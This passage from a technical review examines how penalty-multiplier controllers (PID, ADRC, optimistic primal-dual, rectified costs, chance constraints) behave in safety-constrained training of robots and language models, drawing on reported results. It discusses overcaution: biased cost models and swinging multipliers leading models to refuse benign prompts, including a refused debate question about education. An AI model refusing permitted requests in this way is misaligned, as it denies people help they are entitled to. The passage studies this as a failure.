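A newer method tries to keep noise out of the running sum. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, store a memory u and calculate the penalty from it at each update:

λ = max(0, u + ρ × (cost − limit))

u ← u + β × (λ − u)

The policy trains against λ, while u moves only a fraction β of the way towards λ at each update. While λ is above zero, this is PI control with a proportional gain of ρ and an integral gain of β × ρ. It differs from PI control when the policy is well inside the limit, because λ drops to zero at once and u shrinks by the fraction β at every update until the old penalty is gone. Once u is zero, noise in the readings doesn't change it as long as the policy clearly meets the limit.

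The team first compared the new rule with a classical method that sets u equal to λ at every update, which is the new rule with β = 1. On small linear problems with noisy measurements, the two methods had similar average violations (0.043 and 0.037), but the new rule's memory moved about 200 times less. The ordinary multiplier's memory also barely moved, but its average violation was 0.60.

The penalty can still fluctuate when the memory is steady, because ρ multiplies the latest noisy reading. Liu and colleagues proved that, with a fixed batch size, the method is only guaranteed to get within some distance of the solution. The part of that distance due to noise in the penalty shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving that part takes four times as much data per update. In their tests on very noisy problems with a curved objective, averaging the readings made the method's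 internal signal much steadier, but the share of late updates that met the limit within a small tolerance fell from 100 to 74 percent. They tested the method on planning, pricing and ranking problems, which are very different from fine-tuning a language model.

### Choosing the gains

PID has three settings to tune instead of the ordinary rule's one, plus any smoothing it needs. The right values depend on the units of the reward. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the right λ is ten times as large, and every gain has to grow by the same factor to give the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues largely solved this problem by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. In PointGoal1, training then looked nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. A similar correction would suit language models, since the spread of scores may differ greatly between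 reward models.

Other teams have found PID less dependable. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different way to enforce limits, found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a simulated car, PID lowered the average episode cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

The most direct check is more recent. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They measured how often it broke the limit after first reaching it:

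| Task | Violations, ordinary rule | Violations, PI control | Best return, ordinary rule | Best return, PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.76 | None |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

PI control made λ steadier in all four tasks, but it reduced violations in only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PI control "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves" it, because the difficulty is now in choosing the gains.

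Their gains support that conclusion but also weaken the comparison. They tested a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. By their formula, if a robot was 25 over the limit, the running sum would add 0.0025 to λ per update, and the proportional term would add the same amount once. Reaching λ = 1 would take about 400 updates, or 8 million simulation steps. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains at least 100 times as large, even after adjusting for their dividing costs by ten. So the PI controller was probably close to a very slow integral controller, which would explain both the calm λ and the failure in Goal1. The result is good evidence that PID doesn't work without tuning, but much weaker evidence about a well-tuned controller.

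Spoor and colleagues also question whether training should aim for fewer violations along the way. In the two harder tasks, the ordinary rule ended with higher returns than a fixed λ set to its best value, apparently because it let the robot learn the task before correcting its safety. If developers can save the best policy from training, the swings may be worth tolerating.

Later work has tried to set the gains automatically. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that affects the cost, from noise to the policy's own learning, as one unknown disturbance. The method estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts λ to cancel it. It also estimates how fast the correction must be to keep training stable.

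The method's second component is a moving target. Forcing a very unsafe policy to meet the limit immediately would build up a huge penalty, so the controller starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real limit. λ responds to the gap between the cost and this target. Once the target stops moving, the formula is the same as PID, with gains calculated from three other settings, so the advantage over PID must come from the moving target and the way the method picks its gains.

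The team tested the ordinary rule, PID and ADRC with four reinforcement learning algorithms in two driving tasks. PID broke the limit less often than the ordinary rule in seven of the eight pairings of algorithm and task, a better record than in the work of Spoor and colleagues. ADRC broke it least often in all eight. The gains varied a lot. With one algorithm, violations fell from 80.9 percent of training under the ordinary rule to 70.5 percent with PID and 40.6 percent with ADRC in the first task, but only from 75.3 to 73.3 and 71.2 percent in the second.

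Removing either the moving target or the automatic adjustment made ADRC worse. In one test, the full method broke the limit 33 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent without the moving target, 54 percent without the automatic adjustment and 79 percent for PID. Tuning still mattered, since changing one of the remaining gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent. Every setting Zhang and colleagues report for that gain beat PID, but a developer who picked the wrong one would lose most of the benefit.

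### A wrong cost signal

All these controllers respond to the measured cost, so they can't correct errors in the measurement. If a cost model scored every answer 0.5 too low in the worked example, x would settle at 1.5 instead of 1. Better damping would reduce the swings, but x would still settle at 1.5 whatever the proportional gain, because the running sum keeps changing until the measured cost equals the limit.

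A cost model that scores harmless answers about balloons or computer processes as dangerous leads to overcaution. The false scores raise the average measured cost, and the controller increases the penalty until the policy gives fewer of those answers. PID control would make this overrefusal steady instead of intermittent. The measured cost would stay at the limit, as it would with an accurate cost model, so a developer would have to test the model's refusals directly to detect the error.

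## What language-model training runs show

To show that a swinging penalty makes a language model alternate between overrefusal and underrefusal, researchers would need to log three things in the same run: the multiplier λ, the average cost, and how often the model refuses safe prompts. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no run with all three. A few published runs track λ or the cost, so their data can be used to test parts of the argument.

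### Safe RLHF over three rounds

The best-documented run is still Safe RLHF, from 2023. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model already fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions. Human raters judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45 percent of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo score, based on head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca's, which on the usual scale means it would win about 89 percent of comparisons between the two.

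The team changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Policy learning rate | Falls over the round | Constant | Constant |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Dai and colleagues published one plot of λ, from the first round, together with a moving average of the cost. They report that λ falls once the model meets the limit, which keeps training from over-optimising for harmlessness. That is half of the predicted cycle. In the other half, the cost would climb back over the limit after λ had fallen, but they don't mention this happening. The moving average would also hide any quick swings.

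The first round may have gone smoothly because of where it started. Alpaca's answers fell almost evenly on either side of zero cost, so the round probably began close to its limit. λ started at 1, which gave cost half the weight from the first update. The worked example, by contrast, started at twice the limit with no penalty.

Two other features of the method probably steadied it. Dai and colleagues charge half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. The two halves recombine, so the policy maximises

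(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL

With β at 0.1, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, however high λ goes. The training also includes a supervised loss that keeps fitting the policy to Alpaca's original instruction data. This pulls the policy towards ordinary helpful answers, so it should discourage blanket refusal, especially in the first round, when the supervised loss has the most weight.

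The three rounds were separate runs. Each began with new reward and cost models, a new mix of prompts, a new reference model and a λ the team set by hand, which would have ended any cycle in progress. In the first two rounds the model mainly became safer, and in the third it mainly became more helpful while staying about as safe. Dai and colleagues credit the automatic adjustment of λ for the change in the third round, but the new reward model and prompts could also have caused it.

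For comparison, the team trained models with λ replaced by a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Alpaca's. Models trained with weights of 0.5 and below gained helpfulness at the expense of safety, and those with weights of 5 and above gained safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

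That last result is a little surprising, since a fixed weight equal to the right λ should lead to the same policy. The right value may have fallen between the weights they tried. Changing λ during training may also help the policy learn, as Spoor and colleagues found with simulated robots. Safe RLHF's final model beat all seven alternatives, so if λ did swing, the swings didn't ruin the result. But training may have happened to stop at a good point in a swing, and one good final model can't rule that out.

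### The refusals that Safe RLHF didn't count

Dai and colleagues didn't measure how often their models refuse safe prompts. Their evaluation prompts came from 14 categories of harm, open-source datasets and their own attempts to provoke harmful answers. The rise in helpfulness shows that the final model was not useless, but a judge may well count a good refusal as helpful on these prompts. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) used GPT-4 to grade several models on the Safe RLHF test set and found that helpfulness and harmlessness scores tended to rise together. They suspect this is because GPT-4 gives safer models higher marks for helpfulness when the questions are sensitive.

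Some of the sample answers Dai and colleagues published are borderline. When asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model offered a few, such as smaller classes and less pressure on teachers. The third-round model refused on the grounds that this goes against the principle of equitable education. Dai and colleagues list the earlier answer as a successful attack. But a student preparing for a debate might ask the same question, and refusing to answer that student would be overcautious.

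Another sample contains both a refusal and a harmful answer. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model refused to answer, suggested some weapons, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues see such answers as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless.

Liang and colleagues measured overrefusal in a newer model that they trained with Safe RLHF, but they tested only the finished model, so their result can't show whether refusals rose and fell during training.

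### One rise and fall in 20 steps

Du and colleagues tracked λ in a much shorter run. Their method replaces reinforcement learning with a form of DPO. It relies on the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give the cost of an answer:

cost = (reward − β × log(policy / reference) + constant) / λ

Here "policy" and "reference" stand for the probabilities that the two models assign to the answer. A first model, trained on helpfulness rankings, supplies the reward. The formula turns the policy's probabilities into a prediction of which answer raters will find more harmful, and training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the raters' harmfulness rankings.

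In most of their runs, λ stayed fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adaptive version started from the finished model with λ = 2 and trained for only 20 more steps, which took less than an hour. λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. This matches the prediction that λ changes direction when the cost crosses the limit, but the update rule already guarantees that. The run was too short for the cost to cross the limit a second time, so it could show at most one overshoot.

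Du and colleagues also proved that, given enough rounds and good enough data, their method approaches the best policy that stays within the limit. But the proof covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds of training, not the policy from the last round.

Their results were very sensitive to the cost limit:

| Cost limit | Harmlessness (higher is safer) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
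| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

The harmlessness score is the average cost with its sign reversed. Loosening the limit by 0.2 raised the cost by 8.1, but the increase should have been about 0.2 if training had settled at the limit each time. Between the two middle rows, the limit changes by 0.005 but the cost changes by 1.5. The team scored these models with a different cost model from the one used in training, but a difference in scale is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

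One possible explanation is that the starting model had an average cost of about 1.5. A limit of 1.4 would then push λ up from the first step, while a limit of 1.6 would let it fall. After 20 steps, the two runs would still be moving apart. The released model would then depend heavily on when training stopped, as the argument about oscillation predicts, but without repeated swings. Chance differences between runs could also explain the result. Training several models with the same limit would help tell these explanations apart.

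The table is hard to reconcile with the team's claim that adapting λ greatly improved the model. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the team's model with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, which beats the first three rows on both measures. The adaptive runs in the table may have used a different setup from the runs behind that claim.

### Looking one update ahead

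*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, published by Yining Li, Peizhong Ju and Ness Shroff in February 2026, deals most directly with oscillation in language models. Its optimistic method makes each update in two stages. It first moves both the policy and λ provisionally, using information from the previous update. It then goes back and makes the real move, adjusting each according to where the other is expected to be.

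The first test of the optimistic method was a toy problem with one prompt and two possible answers. The risky answer has a reward of 1 and the safe answer a reward of 0, and the policy may give the risky answer at most 30 percent of the time. The reference model already gives the risky answer exactly 30 percent of the time, so the best policy is the reference model, with λ at 1 to cancel the extra reward. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, and both step sizes are 0.6. The optimistic method converged steadily to this solution, while standard training kept swinging around it.

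The curvature formula from earlier explains the failure. At a probability of 0.3, this KL penalty has a curvature of 0.05/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24. If the policy and λ update together, swings grow whenever the multiplier step is larger than the curvature, and the step here, 0.6, is about two and a half times the curvature. With the type of policy update the paper analyses, each swing near the solution is about two-thirds larger than the last. The growth has to stop eventually, because λ can't go below zero and a probability must stay between 0 and 1. This may be why the paper describes the result as both divergence and persistent oscillation.

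These swings would shrink if the multiplier step were below 0.24. They would also shrink if λ were updated from the policy's newest probabilities; by the same calculation, each cycle's swing would then be about 71 percent as large as the last. The toy problem therefore shows only that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability at every step size, not that standard training with a KL penalty fails in general.

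### The convergence theorem

The paper's main theorem says that the optimistic method's last iterate converges. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare.
2. All rewards and costs lie between −R and R, for some number R.
3. The reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

If training can also set the answer probabilities exactly, then after t updates

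KL(best policy, current policy) + (best λ − current λ)² ≤ constant × ρ^(t−1)

where ρ is less than 1, so the bound shrinks by the same factor at every update. With a single cost limit and the step sizes that the paper suggests, ρ is the larger of 3R/(3R + β) and about 0.79. If β were zero, the first expression would equal 1 and the bound would never shrink. The theorem therefore depends on the KL penalty as well as on looking ahead.

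Convergence can also be slow. If scores range from −10 to 10 and β is 0.1, the suggested multiplier step is about 0.03 and ρ is about 0.997, so halving the bound takes about 210 updates.

The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, which can't set its answer probabilities exactly. For this case, the paper also assumes that small parameter changes cause only small changes in log probabilities, and that each update is close to the exact one. The policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution. The bound on the remaining error is up to 2/(1 − ρ) times a term for the inaccuracy of each update, and in this example 2/(1 − ρ) is about 600. Unless each update is very accurate, the bound is too loose to tell us much about the final model.

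### PI control under another name

For the language-model experiments, the team used a simpler version. The policy trained with ordinary PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses, and the only correction that the paper describes is in the rule for λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × (2g(t) − g(t−1))

Here g(t) is the latest push on λ, and it is positive when the policy exceeds the limit. If the push has just grown from 1 to 1.5, the rule uses 2, the value the push would reach if it grew by the same amount again in the next update.

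Adding up all the updates shows what kind of controller this is. Apart from a constant that depends on the first step,

ln λ now = ln λ at the start + α × (sum of all pushes) + α × (latest push)

The middle term is integral control and the last is proportional control, so this is a PI controller with equal gains acting on the logarithm of λ. The search found no language-model study that describes its safety multiplier as PID-controlled, but this one uses two of the three PID terms.

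Equal gains don't add much damping. In the worked example, where the controller acts on λ itself, setting both gains to 0.1 leaves 19 percent of the swing after each cycle, down from 27 percent. Updating the policy and λ in turn gives the same improvement, because each change removes exactly one update of lag.

The team retrained Alpaca-7B using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round and about 27,000 training prompts. They chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable. The optimistic version ended within the limit and with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic model also scored better on average for both helpfulness and safety.

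A small change to the multiplier rule improved a 7-billion-parameter model, which is the best direct evidence that the behaviour of λ can affect the final result. It is weaker evidence of oscillation, because the paper describes the standard method's problem as "degraded safety performance at convergence", meaning a worse final model rather than repeated violations of the limit. The team also didn't count refusals, so the experiment can't show whether either model became overcautious at any point.

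### From extreme settings to ordinary ones

The settings in these studies differ a lot:

| Study | Policy learning rate (millionths) | Multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | 9.65 at its highest | 0.01 |
| Dai and colleagues, rounds 2 and 3 | 9.65 | 0.04 |
| Du and colleagues | 30 | 0.5 |
| *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* | 50 | 0.5 |

Compared with Safe RLHF, the deliberately unstable runs used a policy learning rate about 5 times as high and a multiplier step 12.5 to 50 times as large. Their instability is consistent with the worked example, in which a large enough multiplier step causes instability, but Safe RLHF could be far below that threshold.

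Oscillation would also be much slower at Safe RLHF's settings. In the worked example, cycle length is roughly proportional to 1/√(policy step × multiplier step) when damping is weak. If language models behave similarly, a cycle that takes 20 updates in the unstable runs would take roughly 160 to 320 with Safe RLHF's step sizes. An ordinary run that shows no oscillation could therefore have settled, or it could have stopped before completing the first cycle. To find out which, a developer could repeat one long run with multiplier steps from 0.01 to 0.5, keep everything else constant, and log λ and refusals throughout.

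However, it is unclear which settings count as ordinary. Du and colleagues used the same nominal multiplier step, 0.5, as their normal setting, so developers do choose steps this large without meaning to cause instability. They built their code on Safe RLHF's. If it applies the same logarithmic rule, a steady breach of 1 would raise λ from 2 to about 5.4 after one update and to their cap of 10 after the next. Their policy learns differently, though, so the same step size may not be equally unstable.

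*RedRFT* (2025) reports that a badly chosen step size made the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilised training. The constraint in that study limited how much gibberish a language model produced, not how much harm.

An experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* went more smoothly. The team fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B, on 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. For each policy update, their algorithm updates the multiplier several times and keeps it within a fixed range. The training objective fell steadily and then levelled off, even though such frequent multiplier updates should encourage swings.

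This objective is the sum of helpfulness and the multiplier times the harm score, so it doesn't show whether either part was still changing. The paper's convergence proof for this algorithm doesn't establish that they had stopped, because it requires the objective to curve as the multiplier changes, and an ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ. The run is still a useful counterexample to the idea that constrained training of a language model always looks unstable.

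### The missing refusal logs

The closest match to the missing experiment is *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which fine-tunes language models under a separate constraint for each training example. In the safety experiment, the team counted refusals only at the end of training, classing a sampled answer to a held-out safety prompt as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". The paper acknowledges that safety tuning can cause overrefusal, but a single count can't show whether refusals rose and then fell during training.

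PID control has a similar gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that ranges from basic methods to reasoning models, discusses PID multipliers alongside standard methods for simulated control tasks. The search for language-model examples was short and may have missed some.

Neither experiment would need new methods. Safe RLHF's code, data and models are public, and testing a few hundred safe prompts that resemble harmful ones every few updates would add little compute compared with the training.

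### How developers say they balance refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training and Alibaba's experiment with a small Qwen model, both described earlier, balance safety against refusals within the reward and don't use a running multiplier. The published accounts of them don't cover the rest of either company's training. It remains unclear whether any leading laboratory uses a running multiplier for its released models.

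Users sometimes notice that a new version of a model refuses much more or much less than the one before. The same oscillation could cause this change, but so could a different base model, new training data, a revised usage policy or a different system prompt. To link the change to the multiplier, a developer would have to confirm that it trained both models with one, and ideally publish the values of λ from each run.

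## How overrefusal and violation arise without oscillation

Oscillation would make a model overcautious at some training steps and permissive at others, so a run that stopped at either extreme would normally leave only one of these faults. But a single model can have both at once. In Al Hasan and Biswas' comparison of finished models, Airavata often refused benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to some toxic ones.

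Measuring both error rates at each saved checkpoint shows whether a run is oscillating. If overrefusal and violation peak at different steps, the run is alternating between them. If both stay high throughout, the cause is something other than oscillation. The constraint may limit only the average cost, the cost measurements may be wrong, or the policy updates may not use λ.

### Ten prompts with an average cost of zero

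Suppose the cost limit is 0 and a batch contains five dangerous prompts and five safe ones that sound dangerous. The scores are invented.

| Prompts | Response | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dangerous | Refusal | −3 | −9 |
| 2 dangerous | Harmful answer | +10 | +20 |
| 3 safe | Refusal | −3 | −9 |
| 2 safe | Helpful answer | −1 | −2 |

The costs add up to zero, so the policy exactly meets the limit and λ doesn't change, even though the policy answers 40 percent of the dangerous prompts and refuses 60 percent of the safe ones. The needless refusals help it stay within the limit. If it answered those three safe prompts at a cost of −1 each, the average cost would rise to 0.6 and λ would increase.

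A policy that could adjust each answer separately probably wouldn't stay there. On the dangerous prompts, a harmful answer has a cost 13 points higher than a refusal, while on the safe prompts, a helpful answer has a cost only 2 points higher. With λ at 1, the policy would gain from both faults only if the reward model scored harmful answers more than 13 points above refusals and helpful answers less than 2 points above them. More likely, the policy hasn't learned to tell the prompts apart, which the average doesn't show.

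Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their smallest example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so λ would fall despite the second answer's positive cost.

### Counting only the harm

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost with max(0, cost), so a very safe answer earns no credit that could offset a harmful one. The penalty weight follows

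λ ← min(cap, λ + step × average of max(0, cost))

In the ten-prompt batch, the average rectified cost is 2, so λ rises until the harmful answers stop or λ reaches its cap, and it never falls. RePO trains on reward alone for answers the cost model scores as safe, and applies the penalty only to the others.

In principle, this should also reduce overrefusal. In the earlier example, a helpful answer about balloons had a cost of −2 and a refusal had a cost of −3, so refusing scored higher once λ passed 3. After rectification, both costs are zero, so refusing does not score higher at any value of λ. But if the cost model wrongly scores a safe answer slightly above zero, the penalty on that answer can only grow for the rest of the run.

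Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with RePO and compared them with Safe RLHF models. In the table, an answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

| Model | Average cost | Safe answers | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B at the start | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
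| Llama-3.2-3B at the start | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe answers offset unsafe ones in the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was almost 7 below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. Some training runs started on prompts for which Alpaca's average cost already met the limit, although almost half of its answers were unsafe. Near the end of training, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with a few answers under RePO.

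It is less certain how much of RePO's advantage came from rectification. For Llama, the RePO run multiplied rewards by 0.05 and used a policy learning rate 2.5 times that of the Safe RLHF run. The listed Safe RLHF settings include no such scaling. Average reward rose slightly with RePO and fell with Safe RLHF, which suggests that RePO didn't simply refuse more. But the tests didn't include a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, so RePO's effect on overrefusal remains unknown.

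### Both faults in a simulated robot

Averages hide the same combination in robot training. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a robot that causes no harm in 90 of 100 episodes and has a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25.

They then measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes for several standard methods. On one navigation task, a method called CPO met the limit with an average cost of 19, but it did little of the task. Its return was only 2.9, while three other methods reached about 25 at average costs of around 50. CPO was still sometimes very unsafe, with an average cost of 139 in its worst episodes.

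Stricter constraints didn't solve this, even when they targeted the worst episodes directly. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods on the same task. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the worst episodes stayed above about 130. Similar methods did succeed on tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Success seems to depend on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If the same holds for language models, a tighter limit will help only a policy that already samples safe, helpful answers fairly often.

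### Limiting how many answers fail

A developer can also limit the share of bad outcomes instead of their average. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do this for supervised fine-tuning, where new training data may weaken a model's earlier safety training. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure how much the model's loss on the safe response has risen since fine-tuning began. They then require

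share of examples whose loss has risen by more than τ ≤ α

where τ is the largest acceptable rise and α is the share allowed to exceed it. This is a chance constraint.

They prove that an average limit can't replace it. If the average rise is limited to 0.1, almost 20 percent of examples can have rises above 0.5 as long as the rest have none. The proof assumes rises are never negative, which keeps the share of failures below 20 percent. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so very safe refusals lower the average and allow more failures.

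A share jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold, so it gives no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth enough upper bound, the average of max(0, 1 + s × (rise − τ)), where s sets the slope. In their main experiments, τ was 0.1, α was 0.05 and s was 10. With those numbers the formula simplifies to

average of max(0, rise) ≤ 0.005

So in practice the method still limits an average, but one in which improvements can't cancel damage. RePO's rectified cost works the same way.

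The algorithm keeps no running multiplier. At each step it checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning update would break the constraint, and if so adds the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee assumes exact measurements, but the experiments estimated the constraint from ten examples at a time.

The team fine-tuned three models on data in which half the examples were harmful, then tested them on 700 harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, which gave harmful responses to 35.0 percent of the prompts before this fine-tuning:

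| Task | Harmful responses, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful responses, chance constraint | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Sorting news by topic | 54.5% | 34.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| School mathematics | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The method preserved the model's initial safety, but Llama-3.1-8B had very little to begin with. It gave harmful responses to 78.6 percent of the prompts before fine-tuning and 77.6 to 79.4 percent afterward. The mathematics results also show a large loss of usefulness, though accuracy was only 17.0 percent at the start.

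Entesari and Fazlyab also solved the same constrained problem with a running multiplier. Using the multiplier raised harmful responses from 30.3 to 38.0 percent on the mathematics task and from 32.4 to 34.6 percent on the news task, but slightly lowered them on the sentiment task. Most of the benefit on the news and sentiment tasks therefore seems to come from the constraint rather than from dropping the multiplier. They didn't test for overrefusal, but the same constraint could probably protect against it if the safety dataset included helpful answers to safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

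### A safety test before release

High-confidence safe RLHF keeps the average limit but demands evidence that the final model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

The constant K depends on the sample size and the confidence required. After training, the algorithm scores the model's answers to held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

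With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 4 and 90 percent confidence, the measured average has to be about 0.08 below the limit. This margin guards against a lucky estimate, but it does little to stop refusals from offsetting violations. If refusals in the ten-prompt example scored −4 instead of −3, the average would be −0.6. A model that behaved this way on 4,000 prompts would pass easily while still overrefusing and producing violations.

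The pessimistic training limit may help more, because a mixture of very harmful and very safe answers has a large standard deviation. Under the published gradient formula, training penalizes making an answer safer if it is already more than 1/K standard deviations safer than average. This could discourage some needless refusals, though the effect is small unless K is large.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, every model passed the safety test and met the limit on a separate large dataset. Chittepu and colleagues also ran one trial with Llama-3.2-3B at each of five limits. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55 percent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30 percent. None of these tests measured how often models refused safe prompts.

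Another approach compares a policy's whole range of costs with a reference model's. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) orders each model's answers from safest to most harmful and looks for a policy that is safer at every rank. Its constraint requires the average of max(0, reference cost − policy cost) over all ranks to reach a set level. But ranks where the policy is more harmful count as zero, so improvements elsewhere can still satisfy the constraint. The researchers acknowledge that the measure alone doesn't prove an improvement at every rank. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the most harmful ranks more weight. The researchers report fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

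### Enforcing the wrong limit

Even a well-chosen constraint depends on accurate cost estimates. The 2025 safety test, for instance, used a cost model trained only on rankings, so its scale has no fixed zero. Meeting a limit of 0 therefore doesn't establish that answers are safe by any outside standard.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, works out what a biased reading does to the multiplier. Let the bias be the measured rate of harmful answers minus the true rate. If λ stops changing, there are three possibilities:

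| Final λ | True rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Between zero and its cap | Equal to limit − bias |
| Zero | At or below limit − bias |
| At its cap | At or above limit − bias |

If the limit is 10 percent and the readings are 4 points too high, λ holds the true rate at 6 percent. If the readings are 16 points too high, the effective target is −6 percent, which no policy can reach, so λ climbs to its cap. If the readings are far too low, the policy seems to meet the limit from the start, and λ falls to zero.

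A cost model can score safe answers too high because they contain sensitive words, a fault that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) finds in Safe RLHF. If the same model also scores some harmful answers too low, the two errors can cancel in the average cost. The policy can then be both overcautious and harmful while λ stays steady.

Han tested the theory on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. Training had two limits: the policy should help with at most 10 percent of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 percent of benign ones. Each limit had its own multiplier, with a step of 0.5 and a cap of 10. Jev, a separate model built to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions, estimated how likely each response was to be harmful or a refusal.

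Han distorted these probabilities to change their bias without changing which responses ranked as more harmful. Raising them to the power 0.3 inflates them, turning 0.1 into 0.5, while cubing them deflates them, turning 0.1 into 0.001. With the inflated probabilities, both multipliers climbed steadily to 10 in all three runs. With the deflated ones, the harm multiplier rose a little and then fell back to zero, and an average of 12.2 percent of answers to held-out prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5 percent with the undistorted probabilities.

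The inflated readings gave 7.1 percent, so a multiplier at its cap didn't ruin the policy here. Both penalties were at the same maximum. One pushed the policy to refuse harmful prompts, and the other pushed it not to refuse benign ones.

An ordinary scorer can fail in the same way without deliberate distortion. When Han replaced Jev with a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model, the new scorer estimated the refusal rate on benign prompts at 18 percent, but the true rate was 2 percent. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 over 80 updates, even though the policy rarely refused benign prompts. This pressure against refusing also weakened the limit on harm, much as refusals learned on harmful prompts can spread to safe ones.

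### When λ never reaches the policy

Han's experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This rescaling can cancel λ completely.

On a harmful prompt, Han's basic reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. Adding the penalty gives

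reward = 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

Suppose two answers have p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. With λ at 0, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. With λ at 4, they are 0 and −2. The gap and the standard deviation are both five times as large with λ at 4, so after rescaling the answers score +1 and −1 in both cases, and the policy receives the same update whatever λ is.

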